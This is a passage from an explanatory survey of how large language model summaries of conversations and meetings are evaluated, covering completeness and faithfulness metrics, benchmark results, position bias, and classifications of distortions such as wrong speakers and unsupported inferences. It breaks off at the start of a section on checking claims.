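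They also tested GPT-4-turbo as a judge, with a prompt written for each measure. Its completeness scores correlated fairly well with the human scores on meetings (0.66) and interviews (0.63), but poorly on bookings (0.32). Its conciseness scores were less reliable, with correlations of 0.45 on meetings and 0.02 on bookings. Lee and colleagues note another weakness in their measures, which count every key fact equally. They suggest accounting for relative importance, as the Pyramid method had done two decades earlier.

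### How the key and the matching rule change the score

The summary of the shipping meeting was: "The team will ship on Friday. Lee will fix the login bug by Thursday. Dana said customers had complained." Suppose the key consists of five facts:

1. The team ships on Friday.
2. Shipping depends on the bug fix.
3. Lee will probably finish the fix by Thursday.
4. Three customers cancelled.
5. Sam must sign off.

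The summary conveys fact 1 and omits facts 2, 4 and 5. It includes the person, the task and the day from fact 3, but not the "probably". A strict matcher rejects fact 3, so completeness is 1/5, or 20%. A matcher that ignores the missing "probably" accepts fact 3, which doubles completeness to 2/5, or 40%.

The size of the facts matters just as much. One person could reasonably merge facts 1, 2 and 5 into "the team ships on Friday if Lee fixes the bug and Sam signs off". Another could split fact 1 into "the team will ship" and "the date is Friday", and fact 3 into "Lee will work on the bug" and "Lee will probably finish by Thursday".

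| Key | Completeness if "probably" is required | Completeness if "probably" is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Three facts (1, 2 and 5 merged) | 0/3 (0%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| Five facts, as listed | 1/5 (20%) | 2/5 (40%) |
| Seven facts (1 and 3 split) | 3/7 (43%) | 4/7 (57%) |

The same three sentences score anywhere from 0% to 57%, depending on the key. Completeness scores from studies with different keys are therefore not comparable, but comparing several summaries against one key can still be fair.

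The lenient result for fact 3 may be correct under the matching prompt that Zhou and colleagues used, which counts a fact as supported if the summary states it or a reader can infer it. If the summary says that Lee will fix the bug by Thursday, a reader can infer that Lee will probably do so, and the overstatement earns the summary a point. Detecting this distortion requires comparing the summary's claims with the conversation, which measuring completeness doesn't involve.

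Conciseness is 1/3 with the strict matcher and 2/3 with the lenient one. The sentence about complaints matches nothing in either case, because the key records cancellations. The name "conciseness" is a little misleading, since the score doesn't depend on the number of words. For example, joining the three sentences with "and" would raise conciseness to 100% but make the summary slightly longer.

### OmniCSEval

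Zhou and colleagues applied these measures to OmniCSEval, their benchmark of the 1,800 conversations described earlier, whereas Lee and colleagues had 100 conversations. The 1,800 conversations come from 13 existing collections. Each of 28 language models summarised every conversation, which produced 50,400 summaries.

Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, wrote the first version of the key. It extracted the facts it rated as essential from each conversation, then reviewed its list and rejected those it now classed as inessential. The remaining facts went straight into the key. Four of the researchers reviewed the 4,759 rejected facts, along with the most relevant passages of the conversation and the model's reasons for each rejection. They restored 1,659 of these facts by unanimous agreement. The final key has 27,631 facts, or about 15 per conversation.

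People therefore reviewed only the facts that the model was uncertain about. Gemini 3 Pro alone chose about 94% of the final key, and the researchers could not add facts it had missed. Zhou and colleagues print one full list, for a meeting about the design of a remote control. Four of its 19 key facts record which animal each participant drew in a warm-up exercise. Each of these facts counts as much as the target price of 25 euros, so a summary that reasonably left out the drawings could score at most 15/19, or 79%.

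Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched the key facts to the summaries. It also checked each summary's atomic facts against the conversation to measure faithfulness, the share of those facts that the conversation supports. Zhou and colleagues tested both steps against human labels on 120 summaries. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 score of 0.958 for matching, averaged over matched and unmatched pairs, and a balanced accuracy of 87.1% for faithfulness, where guessing would give 50%. The annotators could consult other language models on difficult cases, so their labels were not entirely independent of machine judgment.

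The matching was also stable. Three repeated runs on 8,400 summaries gave almost the same completeness scores, and two other judges ranked the 28 models in much the same order. These checks support the claim that the benchmark accurately measures how much of the key a summary covers, but they don't test whether the key contains the right facts.

### Results by setting and type of model

GPT-5 had the highest overall completeness, 81.7%. The table compares it with GPT-4o, an older model that does not write out its reasoning before it answers.

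| Setting | GPT-5: completeness / conciseness / faithfulness (%) | GPT-4o: completeness / conciseness / faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 81.8 / 87.8 / 93.1 | 74.1 / 87.7 / 93.9 |
| Customer service | 91.1 / 83.5 / 95.8 | 80.2 / 82.2 / 96.1 |
| Medical consultations | 91.2 / 90.3 / 96.5 | 73.7 / 90.3 / 96.5 |
| Media interviews | 70.1 / 81.3 / 97.5 | 50.4 / 74.0 / 96.7 |
| Meetings | 80.7 / 63.6 / 98.2 | 36.5 / 56.0 / 97.6 |
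| Film and television scripts | 75.1 / 76.7 / 97.1 | 42.5 / 66.4 / 96.8 |
| Overall | 81.7 / 80.5 / 96.4 | 59.6 / 76.1 / 96.3 |

Most models had the greatest difficulty with meetings and scripts, which were by far the longest texts. On average, the 28 models conveyed 73% of the key facts in everyday chats but only 44% in meetings. All 14 models without reasoning conveyed less than half of the key facts in both meetings and scripts. Faithfulness, however, was usually lowest for everyday chats, so frequent omissions in a setting don't necessarily mean frequent misstatements there.

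Some of the low completeness for meetings may come from disagreement about which facts matter. On average, a meeting is nearly ten times as long as a medical consultation but has slightly fewer key facts (19.5 compared with 21.4), so its list of key facts is very selective. A model that chose 20 other facts would score badly, even if some of them were just as useful.

The models with reasoning generally kept more of the key facts. These are models that work through intermediate steps in writing before they answer. Five comparisons between related models show the difference:

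| Model | Completeness without → with reasoning (%) | Conciseness without → with reasoning (%) | Faithfulness without → with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 60.1 → 71.7 | 75.8 → 83.4 | 96.2 → 95.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8 → 68.9 | 76.9 → 83.6 | 95.3 → 93.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 57.3 → 61.7 | 81.4 → 85.8 | 95.5 → 95.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 55.2 → 60.0 | 77.6 → 81.6 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.9 → 56.8 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 92.9 → 92.6 |

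The paper's text gives DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness as 95.7%, but its main results table gives 95.3%. The model's scores in the six settings average 95.7%, so the table's overall figure is probably an error. DeepSeek-R1 is slightly less faithful than DeepSeek-V3 by either figure.

GLM-4.6 and the two smaller Qwen3 models provide the cleanest comparisons, because each is a single model tested with reasoning off and on. Reasoning raised their completeness by 4 to 6 points, about half the difference between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which are separate releases. Faithfulness stayed the same or fell by less than half a point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the risk of hallucination, but for these three models it is safer to say that reasoning did not improve faithfulness.

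The benefit was largest in long conversations. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 4 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 for completeness on chat summaries, but nearly 20 points higher on meeting summaries. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, though. GPT-5-nano used the most reasoning tokens, but its overall completeness was only 65.2%. GLM-4.6 used more reasoning on simple conversations than on complex ones.

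Zhou and colleagues tested models dating from June 2024 to November 2025. They did not test any Claude model, and they used Gemini 3 Pro only to build the key. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released newer models in 2026, so the scores no longer show what the best current models can do. The questions about the key and the scoring also apply to newer models.

### Whether longer summaries explain higher completeness

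Zhou and colleagues gave every model the same brief instruction to summarise the conversation and did not specify a length. Completeness never falls when a summary gets longer, and a summary that copied the whole conversation would score 100%. The Pyramid score avoids this problem by comparing a summary with the best possible summary that has the same number of units.

Conciseness provides some protection. The matcher in OmniCSEval credits only the one sentence that best supports each key fact, so a sentence that only repeats a fact gets no credit. An average meeting has 645 sentences and 19.5 key facts, so a copied transcript would have a conciseness of about 3% at most. But this protection is weak against long, detailed sentences. One model-written medical summary in the appendix has 13 sentences containing 56 atomic facts.

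Zhou and colleagues scored the human-written summaries that came with the 13 collections against the same key, and the results show how much length can matter. The lengths below are averages across the collections in each setting, weighted by the number of conversations from each collection.

| Setting | Length of all key facts (tokens) | Length of human summary (tokens) | Completeness of human summary |
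|---|---|---|---|
| Media interviews | 265 | 47 | 17.7% |
| Meetings | 393 | 113 | 15.1% |
| Everyday chats | 103 | 38 | 38.7% |
| Customer service | 135 | 56 | 32.3% |
| Film and television scripts | 319 | 415 | 49.1% |
| Medical consultations | 253 | 333 | 81.8% |

In four of the settings, the human summaries are less than half as long as the key facts, and their completeness is below 40%. Key facts repeat names that a summary needs to mention only once, but nobody could fit 265 tokens of facts about an interview into 47 tokens. The two settings with longer human summaries have the highest completeness. Length alone isn't enough, though, because the human summaries of scripts are longer than the key facts and still convey only half of them.

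Zhou and colleagues report that the human summaries were less complete overall than those from GPT-4.1-nano, one of the weakest models they tested (39.1% compared with 42.6%). Much of this difference is probably because the human summaries in these collections tend to be very short. Length doesn't explain everything, though, because the human summaries were also less faithful, at 81.6%, and in meetings more than half of their sentences matched no key fact. The people who wrote them may have judged importance differently from Gemini 3 Pro.

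The models' scores also show signs of a length effect. Of the seven large reasoning models, GPT-5 had the highest completeness and the lowest conciseness, while GLM-4.6 had the lowest completeness and the highest conciseness. More than a third of the sentences in GPT-5's meeting summaries earned no credit. This pattern would be expected if GPT-5 wrote longer summaries and GLM-4.6 shorter ones.

The comparisons with and without reasoning are harder to explain by padding, because conciseness rose along with completeness in all five. Adding only irrelevant sentences would have lowered conciseness. But the reasoning models may still have written longer summaries made up mostly of relevant sentences. Zhou and colleagues did not adjust the scores for length, so the results show that reasoning models convey more key facts when they can choose how much to write, but not that they would choose content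 better within a limit of, say, 100 words. Testing that would require giving every model the same limit or comparing completeness at several lengths.

### Where in a conversation content is lost

A completeness score does not show which part of the conversation the missing facts came from. If summaries tended to neglect one part, which researchers call position bias, a reader would know where to check first. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) measures this bias in summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) reviews earlier findings that some models rely heavily on the beginning of a text, especially for extremely short summaries, while others, such as GPT-3.5-Turbo, do so only mildly.

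Three studies of conversations differ on where omissions occur. Zou and colleagues found them spread evenly through the conversation, while Ramnath and colleagues found that the missed turns were mostly in the middle. Zou and colleagues used OLDS, whose labels came from reference summaries, so their finding covers only material that a human writer had chosen to keep. When several turns contained the same omitted words, the labelling program marked only the earliest, which shifted some omissions towards the start.

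Ramnath and colleagues explain their result by noting that many conversations begin with greetings, which they did not count as omissions, and that the model's summaries tended to concentrate on the ending. The sample was small, though, since 57 summaries missed a turn and most of those missed just one. In a conversation of four or five turns, the result also depends a good deal on how the researchers divide it into beginning, middle and end.

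Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, found a tilt towards the beginning. They had four models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and small versions of Llama 3, summarise 1,000 broadcast interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They divided each source into three equal parts and used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, to measure how similar the summary was to each part. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that are clearly more similar to the beginning than to the middle:

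$$\psi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\left(s_{b_i} > s_{m_i} + 0.05\right)$$

Here $s_{b_i}$ and $s_{m_i}$ are the similarities of summary $i$ to the beginning and the middle of its source, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the interviews, the score ranged from 4.0% to 6.1%, depending on the model. The average similarities differed only slightly; for GPT-3.5-turbo, they were 0.840 for the beginning, 0.823 for the middle and 0.820 for the end.

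This is weak evidence that the models neglected the rest of the interview. There is no score to match the primacy score for summaries that lean towards the middle by the same margin, and some summaries would lean each way by chance. Similarity also differs from coverage. A broadcast interview often opens with the host introducing the guest and the topic, so even a balanced summary would resemble the opening more than any other part.

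The summary of the shipping meeting shows how these methods can give different results for the same text. The meeting's six turns can be divided into three pairs. By Ramnath and colleagues' standard, the summary misses only turn 6, so the loss is at the end. Compared with a reference that contains all five key facts, the summary omits the condition in turn 2, the cancellations in turn 3, the "probably" in turn 4 and the sign-off in turn 5, so the losses are spread over all three pairs. Similarity can be roughly estimated by counting shared words instead of comparing vectors. Apart from names and function words, the summary shares five words with the first two turns (ship, Friday, fix, login and bug), three with the next two and two with the last two. By that measure, the summary covers the beginning best.

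A summary can also appear biased against one part of a conversation because more of the key facts are there. Suppose a conversation has two key facts at the beginning, six in the middle and two at the end, and a summary omits half of those in each part. Three of the five omissions come from the middle, even though the rate of omission is the same throughout. To measure bias, researchers need to divide the number of omissions in each part by the number of key facts there.

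These studies also do not cover very long conversations. The meeting extracts in OLDS average about 1,150 words, and Alessa and colleagues excluded any source longer than 4,000 tokens. The average meeting in OmniCSEval has more than 10,000. A more direct test would place the same fact at different points in a long transcript and record how often the summary kept it. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* describes a comparable experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), who grouped tweets by dialect and found that summaries could favour whichever group came first. Rearranging a conversation is harder because each turn depends on earlier ones, but researchers could move a self-contained remark, such as Sam's report of the cancellations, without making the rest incoherent.

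## How summaries misrepresent what speakers said

A summary can include most of the important facts in a conversation and still get some of them wrong. Researchers have sorted these errors into several overlapping lists, which the table below combines into nine kinds. The examples come from the shipping meeting, with an extra remark from Sam added for the negation example.

| Kind of distortion | What the summary does | Example |
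|---|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Credits a statement to someone who did not make it | "Dana said customers were furious." Sam said so. |
| Wrong referent | Takes a name or pronoun to mean the wrong person or thing | "Lee is worried about the customers." Lee was worried about the bug. |
| Lost negation | Drops, adds or reverses a "not" | "Sam has tested the fix," when Sam said, "I haven't tested the fix." |
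| Possibility turned into fact | Drops a word such as "could" or "probably" | "Lee will fix the bug by Thursday." |
| Wrong order | Changes the sequence of events or remarks | "Dana approved a Friday release, and Lee then offered to fix the bug." Lee's offer came first. |
| Wrong linking | Attaches a detail to the wrong item | "The fix is due on Friday and the release on Thursday." |
| Changed meaning | Replaces a word or phrase with one that means something else | "Three customers threatened to cancel." They had already cancelled. |
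| Opinion or report stated as fact | Presents what someone said as simply true | "Customers are furious." |
| Added explanation | Supplies a reason, definition or comment that nobody gave | "Three customers cancelled because of the login bug." |

An added explanation with no support in the conversation is a hallucination rather than a distortion. It belongs in the table because it usually starts from something a speaker said, and it can be hard to separate what the speaker meant from what the summariser added.

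A summary that puts events in the wrong order can shift blame. In an example from Ramnath and colleagues, someone asks an assistant for fun shows to watch in the morning. The assistant suggests three, and the person then explains that they meant talk shows. The summary moves this explanation into the original request, so the assistant appears to have ignored it.

Changes of meaning often come from reading a remark too literally. Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024), in *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, give the example of Alyssa, who mocks the singer Fergie's performance of the national anthem by saying the best part is that Fergie "acts like she nailed it". A language model's summary reported that Alyssa liked the performance.

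### Errors made by fine-tuned models

*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first classification of summary errors designed for conversations. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) three models, BART, Pegasus and T5, on conversations with human-written summaries. Annotators, mostly from the research team, then looked for eight types of error in the models' summaries of 100 SAMSum chats and 20 meetings from the AMI collection, without knowing which model had written each summary.

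| Share of summaries with the error (BART / Pegasus / T5) | Chats (%) | Meetings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 55 / 56 / 63 | 90 / 80 / 80 |
| Redundant information | 12 / 7 / 7 | 10 / 60 / 0 |
| Wrong reference to a person | 37 / 25 / 46 | 35 / 35 / 50 |
| Wrong circumstance, such as a date or place | 14 / 16 / 8 | 35 / 30 / 40 |
| Wrong object | 10 / 4 / 2 | 45 / 45 / 55 |
| Wrong negation | 4 / 7 / 1 | 20 / 5 / 25 |
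| Wrong modality, such as "is" for "may be" | 6 / 3 / 5 | 10 / 5 / 20 |
| Wrong tense | 2 / 3 / 2 | 10 / 0 / 10 |

Apart from missing information, the most common error in chat summaries was confusing one person with another. Meeting summaries had this error about as often but had far more errors about objects and circumstances. With only 20 meetings, a single summary changes a figure by five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little.

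Tang, Nair and colleagues also tried to prevent the errors. They trained the models to tell correct summaries from deliberately corrupted ones, and to recognise whether two pieces of a conversation came from the same speaker. For chats, the share of summaries with a wrong reference fell from 37% to 17% for BART and from 46% to 13% for T5. For meetings, the share fell only from 35% to 30% for BART and stayed at 50% for T5.

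Bin Wang and colleagues criticised this classification in *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* because its definitions compare a summary with the human-written reference, which may itself be wrong or incomplete. They also objected to counting missing and redundant information as factual errors. An example in *CONFIT* supports this second objection. An annotator marked every model's summary of a chat as missing information, probably because none mentioned one speaker's relief that a damaged car was not a friend's. By that standard, leaving out Sam's relief would be a factual error in a summary of the shipping meeting.

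Wang and colleagues compared summaries of 150 SAMSum chats with the full conversations. Each chat had one human summary and four from BART or models built on it. Two annotators judged each summary, and a third settled disagreements about whether it contained an error. The error categories were a wrong subject or object, a wrong or unclear pronoun, a wrong negation, a wrong detail (such as a date), a hallucinated event, and anything else.

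Between 36% and 50% of each model's summaries contained at least one error. The most common error was a wrong subject or object, followed by wrong details. Wang and colleagues attribute the subject and object errors to the way conversations scatter information across speakers and turns, which makes it hard to work out who did what to whom. In one chat, a child called Freddie writes to a grandmother, Winnie, who has a broken leg and calls herself "Nanna". One model wrote that "Winnie's Nanna" had broken her leg, as if Winnie and Nanna were different people.

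Three of the four models had extra features for handling dialogue, and one of the three tracked references to people. All three had error rates about 10 points higher than plain BART, although their ROUGE scores were better.

### What changed with large language models

Ferracane and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between these older models and large language models. They had GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, summarise the same dialogues used in two earlier studies, one by Wang and colleagues. The dialogues were chats from SAMSum and everyday spoken conversations from DialogSum. Two linguists marked each passage in the summaries that misrepresented the conversation or was not supported by it, and one of the researchers then classified the errors.

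About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained an error, a lower rate than for any of the older models. Alpaca made more errors than BART on the SAMSum chats but fewer on the DialogSum conversations. GPT-4's error rate was still much higher than the under 5% that an earlier study found for GPT-3's summaries of news articles.

The kinds of error changed more than the overall rate:

| Measure | BART | GPT-4 and Alpaca |
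|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, as a share of all errors | 1% | 38% |
| Logical errors, as a share of all errors | Over 50% | 17% |
| Misattributions, as a share of referential errors | 5% | 58% |

A circumstantial inference is a plausible conclusion that the conversation suggests but does not state. Ferracane and colleagues added this category because older classifications had no suitable place for it. Their category of logical errors includes wrong verbs, wrong negations and events in the wrong order. Referential errors made up a similar share of errors for BART and the newer models, but nearly all of BART's confused what a pronoun or noun referred to. The newer models more often credited a statement or piece of information to the wrong source.

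These percentages describe the mix of errors, not how often a summary contains each kind. If a model makes fewer errors overall, one kind can take up a larger share without becoming more frequent. But a drop in total errors cannot explain a rise from 1% to 38%. The summaries from GPT-4 and Alpaca were more fluent and contained more inferences, some of which went beyond the evidence.

The chats in these studies are short, whereas *TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) used 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. The researchers had a language model suggest three topics for each one, then asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and four smaller open models to summarize each topic in under 50 words. Most of the models exceeded that limit on average. After removing failed outputs, the researchers had professional linguists check the remaining 1,479 summaries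 sentence by sentence.

GPT-3.5-Turbo made errors in 24.0% of its interview summaries and 14.7% of its meeting summaries. The rates for the four smaller models ranged from 37% to 51%. Among these four, larger models were not always more accurate. On the interviews, WizardLM's error rate fell from 51.4% with 7 billion parameters to 38.9% with 13 billion, then rose slightly to 40.3% with 30 billion.

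Errors were also more common when the requested topic was marginal to the conversation. Averaged over the five models, the share of interview summaries containing an error rose from 37.2% for central topics to 46.0% for marginal ones, and the share of meeting summaries rose from 30.4% to 43.6%. When the topic was marginal, most of the models added information from outside the conversation. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this much less, and more often wrote about something else or said that the conversation had not covered the topic. A user makes the same kind of request when asking an AI notetaker what a meeting decided about a barely mentioned subject.

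*TOFUEVAL* classifies errors into seven types, two of which the earlier lists lacked. One is the reasoning error. For example, an interview about the car industry mentioned three companies' plans to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and a summary gave the total as 300,000 instead of 100,000. The other is opinion stated as fact. A travel expert said that airlines had forfeited the right to regulate themselves, and a summary repeated this as established fact. The remaining types are outside information, wrong references, errors of tense or modality, contradictions, and subtle shifts of meaning, such as writing that a trial will "begin" when it will resume.

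### Errors in conversations with an assistant

Ramnath and colleagues based their classification on two changes that happen when a conversation is summarized. Many turns become a few sentences, and "I" and "you" become "he", "she" or a name. Five of their ten error types therefore concern turns and speakers: wrong order, missed turns, wrong speakers, assumptions about a speaker's identity (such as gender), and viewpoint distortion, which they define as presenting what someone said as fact. The other five concern the content of individual turns: wrong linking, changed meaning, remarks nobody made, added explanations and missing details.

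Annotators applied the list to the 192 Llama 3.3 70B summaries described earlier and found at least one hallucination-type error in 70.3% of them. This count covers wrong speakers, wrong order, assumptions about identity, wrong linking, changed meaning, invented remarks and added explanations, so many of the errors are distortions as defined here. About 62% of the summaries had such an error in the content of a turn, and 24% had one in the order of turns or the identity of speakers. The researchers counted viewpoint distortion separately and found it in 20.8% of the summaries.

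Viewpoint distortions were most common at the start of the summary, because people often open a chat by explaining why they need help and the summary repeats the explanation as fact. Invented remarks and added explanations were most common at the end, where the model often added a comment of its own. One summary ended by suggesting "a misunderstanding" about how an assistant would share playlists, which neither party had mentioned.

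Set beside the earlier results, 70.3% looks like a sharp decline in quality:

| Study | Conversations | Summarising models | Summaries with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 150 chats | BART and three variants | 36–50% |
| Ferracane and colleagues | Chats and everyday dialogues | GPT-4 | About 23% |
| Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues | 50 interviews, 50 council meetings | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 24.0% and 14.7% |
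| Ramnath and colleagues | 192 chats with an assistant | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.3% |

But the studies measured different things. Ramnath and colleagues looked for more types of error and describe their labelling of changed meaning as moderately harsh. They also counted a whole summary as faulty if it had one faulty sentence, and their summaries averaged more than four sentences. Each type of error, when present, usually affected only one or two sentences. The 70.3% therefore does not show that Llama 3.3 70B is less accurate than BART. To compare their accuracy, both models would have to be tested on the same conversations with the same rules.

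The result is also weak evidence about meetings, because every conversation had two parties who took turns and were labeled "Human" and "Assistant". These labels probably explain why no summary assumed a speaker's gender or race, an error the researchers had noticed in summaries of SAMSum chats. None of the four studies tested a model released in 2026, so the kinds of error they found are a better guide to current systems than the error rates.

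### Crediting the right speaker in a meeting

In a typed chat, the software records who wrote each message. A meeting recorder has to identify speakers by their voices, and it can make mistakes when people interrupt or talk over each other. *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (Vispute, Mishra and Saxena, 2026) points out that crediting words to the wrong person can give someone a commitment they never made, while an ordinary transcription error such as a missing word makes the record less complete.

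The usual measure of transcription accuracy ignores speakers. It is the word error rate, which adds up the wrong words ($S$), missing words ($D$) and extra words ($I$) and divides by the number of words spoken ($N$):

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

A variant called cpWER uses the same formula but compares each speaker's words separately. Suppose a transcript of the shipping meeting has every word right but attributes Sam's turn 3, "Customers are furious. Three cancelled this week," to Dana. The ordinary word error rate is zero. cpWER counts seven missing words for Sam and seven extra words for Dana, which makes 14 errors in a 43-word meeting, or 33%.

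Vispute and colleagues used a stricter version in which each person must also keep the same identity from one meeting to the next. They tested eight systems on 129 office meetings, on the same meetings with added noise, and on recordings of dinner parties. The office meetings had three to seven speakers, and about 30% of the speech in them overlapped. The best system, a product of the researchers' own company, had an average error rate of 47.1%, and the next best had 54.8%. These figures include misheard and missing words as well as wrong speakers, and the systems had only one audio channel. Even so, a summariser that relies on such a transcript starts with many errors already in its input.

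*Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), which reviews a series of competitions in transcribing meetings, argues that a language model can correct or compensate for some errors in a transcript's words and speaker labels and still produce a useful summary. This seems likely when the conversation contains a clue. If a transcript labelled Lee's offer to fix the bug as Sam's, but Dana replied "Thanks, Lee", the model could work out who had spoken. But nothing in the shipping meeting reveals who said that customers were furious, so no summariser could correct that label from the text.

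Checking a summary against the transcript does not reveal when the transcript itself names the wrong speaker. If the transcript wrongly attributes a remark to Dana, the summary sentence "Dana said customers were furious" matches it, and a checker would pass the sentence. Someone has to listen to the recording or remember the meeting to catch the error. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes a way to involve people during the meeting. A language model writes one short sentence about what each speaker said, which makes a wrong speaker label easier to notice than in a long transcript.

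When a transcript has no speaker labels, summarisers may leave people out or invent them. Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, tested this on French political debates, using small models that a company could run on its own computers. To imitate their company's transcription system, they removed the speaker labels, punctuation and capitals, replaced some words with similar-sounding ones, and jumbled parts of the text.

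Of the two best systems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on similar debates named every speaker in 48.3% of the debates, while Mistral-7B with step-by-step instructions did so in 17.2%. In another 17% of debates, Mistral's summary focused on a single participant, which often made it one-sided. Mistral's summaries also included many made-up names.

The DeepSeek model may have had an advantage, because its training debates came from the same collection as the test debates. When Abrougui and colleagues tried both systems on five of the company's own debates, the DeepSeek model sometimes attributed quotations to politicians who appeared in its training data. Larger models might do better, but any name they gave for a speaker would still be a guess if the transcript did not contain it.

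### Plausible inferences

Researchers disagree about whether a plausible inference is an error. In an example from Ferracane and colleagues, Peyton asks Cameron to bring a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The model's summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Linguists marked this as unsupported, but Ferracane and colleagues argue that such inferences may be reasonable in everyday conversation.

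Their argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. A parent and child, for example, do not tell each other they are related. An outsider reading the summary does not know this, so a summariser that never inferred anything would leave them confused.

The example also shows the weakness of the argument, since people call their partners "honey" too. In another of the paper's examples, Greg calls Betsy "honey" while they argue about who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 infers that they are Johnny's parents. This inference is much safer because Greg and Betsy evidently share the job of collecting Johnny, but both inferences fall into the same category.

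The consequences of a mistake also matter. Ferracane and colleagues say that inferring from talk about blood sugar that a patient has diabetes would be more serious than guessing at a family relationship. A manager who read in a summary of the shipping meeting that customers cancelled because of the login bug might expect fixing the bug to stop the cancellations. Nobody in the meeting said the bug was the cause, and the real cause could have been a price increase.

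Other studies set different limits on what a summary may infer. Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues accept anything the conversation implies, as well as everyday common knowledge. Ramnath and colleagues are much stricter. One of their example errors is a summary that says someone asked for a steak recipe "probably because they were hungry". Although this is worded as a guess, they count it as an error because the summariser supplied the reason.

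Whether evaluators count circumstantial inferences as errors affects how much newer models seem to have improved. If evaluators accepted all of these inferences, the number of errors would fall by 38% for GPT-4 and Alpaca but only 1% for BART. A study that reports the inferences separately lets readers apply their own standard. For a business or medical summary, it seems sensible to count an inference as an error if it appears as fact and someone might act on it. If the summary instead says "Three customers cancelled, possibly because of the login bug", the manager can at least see that the cause needs checking.

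### Claims without a named speaker

A second dispute is about whether a summary must mark every claim as something a speaker said. The argument for doing so is that speakers can be wrong or dishonest, and the summariser usually cannot check. In the data that Ramnath and colleagues used, one assistant claimed to have clicked a "Play" button. The summary said the assistant "mentioned clicking" it, which is accurate whether or not the assistant clicked anything. By the same rule, "The assistant began looking up a recipe" is a viewpoint distortion, because the conversation shows only that the assistant said it was doing this.

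Applying the rule everywhere would mean rejecting many summaries that most readers would accept. A human-written summary of Freddie's chat begins, "Winnie has broken her leg", and Wang and colleagues present it as correct. Under the stricter rule it would be an error, since the only evidence is Winnie's own message. Ramnath and colleagues call viewpoint distortion subjective, leave it out of their hallucination count and advise users to decide whether it matters for their purpose. They also note that an earlier benchmark, DialSummEval, does not treat it as an error.

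Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues take a middle position, objecting only when a summary presents an opinion as a fact. Their rule would allow "Three customers cancelled", which Sam reported as a fact, but not "The airlines have forfeited the right to self-regulate", which was one expert's judgment. This keeps summaries readable, but it doesn't protect readers from false factual claims. If Sam had miscounted the cancellations, the summary would repeat the mistake without showing that the number came from Sam.

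Summaries that name speakers sometimes name the wrong one. "Dana said customers had complained" misattributes the remark if someone else made it, an error that "customers had complained" avoids by naming no speaker. Models that attribute more may have more speaker errors and fewer viewpoint distortions, so a study that counts only one type of error will favour one style of summary. When the transcript's speaker labels are unreliable, "one participant said that three customers had cancelled" avoids both errors. Where people disagree, or where it matters who made a promise, the summary needs the name, and someone should check it.

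### Omissions that distort

The third dispute is about omissions, such as leaving out Sam's sign-off. Without it, "The team will ship on Friday" makes Dana's decision sound firmer than it was, and a reader might tell customers that the release is certain.

The studies disagree about how to classify omissions. Tang, Nair and colleagues listed all missing information among their factual errors, but Wang and colleagues rejected that. Ferracane and colleagues counted a missing detail as a logical error only if including it would have made the summary correct.

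Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues had linguists label which summary sentences were inconsistent with the conversation. The linguists agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.42 for interviews and 0.34 for meetings. Their written explanations showed one cause of the disagreement: some linguists had marked a sentence as inconsistent because the summary was incomplete. The researchers treated these labels as mistakes and removed them in a second review.

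Keeping omission and distortion separate avoids counting one fault twice. If a missing fact lowers both completeness and faithfulness, a model that writes short summaries will seem inaccurate as well as incomplete. Most omissions also do not affect the accuracy of the rest of the summary. If a summary leaves out the three cancellations, the reader lacks some useful information but has no false belief about the release date.

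The missing sign-off is different because it changes what another sentence means. One way to tell the two kinds of omission apart is to put the missing fact back and check whether the existing sentence needs correcting. "The team will ship on Friday" needs no correction when the cancellations are restored, but it must become "The team will ship on Friday if Sam signs off" when the sign-off is. By this test, the omissions that distort are mostly of conditions, exceptions, doubts and later changes of mind.

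The test still requires judgment. Lee's worry about the bug does not contradict the release date, but some readers would take a firm date to mean that nobody had doubts. An evaluator also has to compare the summary sentence with the whole discussion, because a speaker may qualify a statement much later. If Dana had mentioned the sign-off half an hour after setting the date, a checker that looked only at the passage most similar to the summary sentence would find "we ship Friday" and accept the sentence.

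## Checking a summary's statements against the conversation

To find distortions and hallucinations, a checker has to determine whether the conversation supports each statement in the summary. Most methods split the summary into claims, find the turns relevant to each claim, decide whether those turns support it, and combine the verdicts into a score.

The summary of the shipping meeting has one claim per sentence:

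| Claim | Relevant turns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
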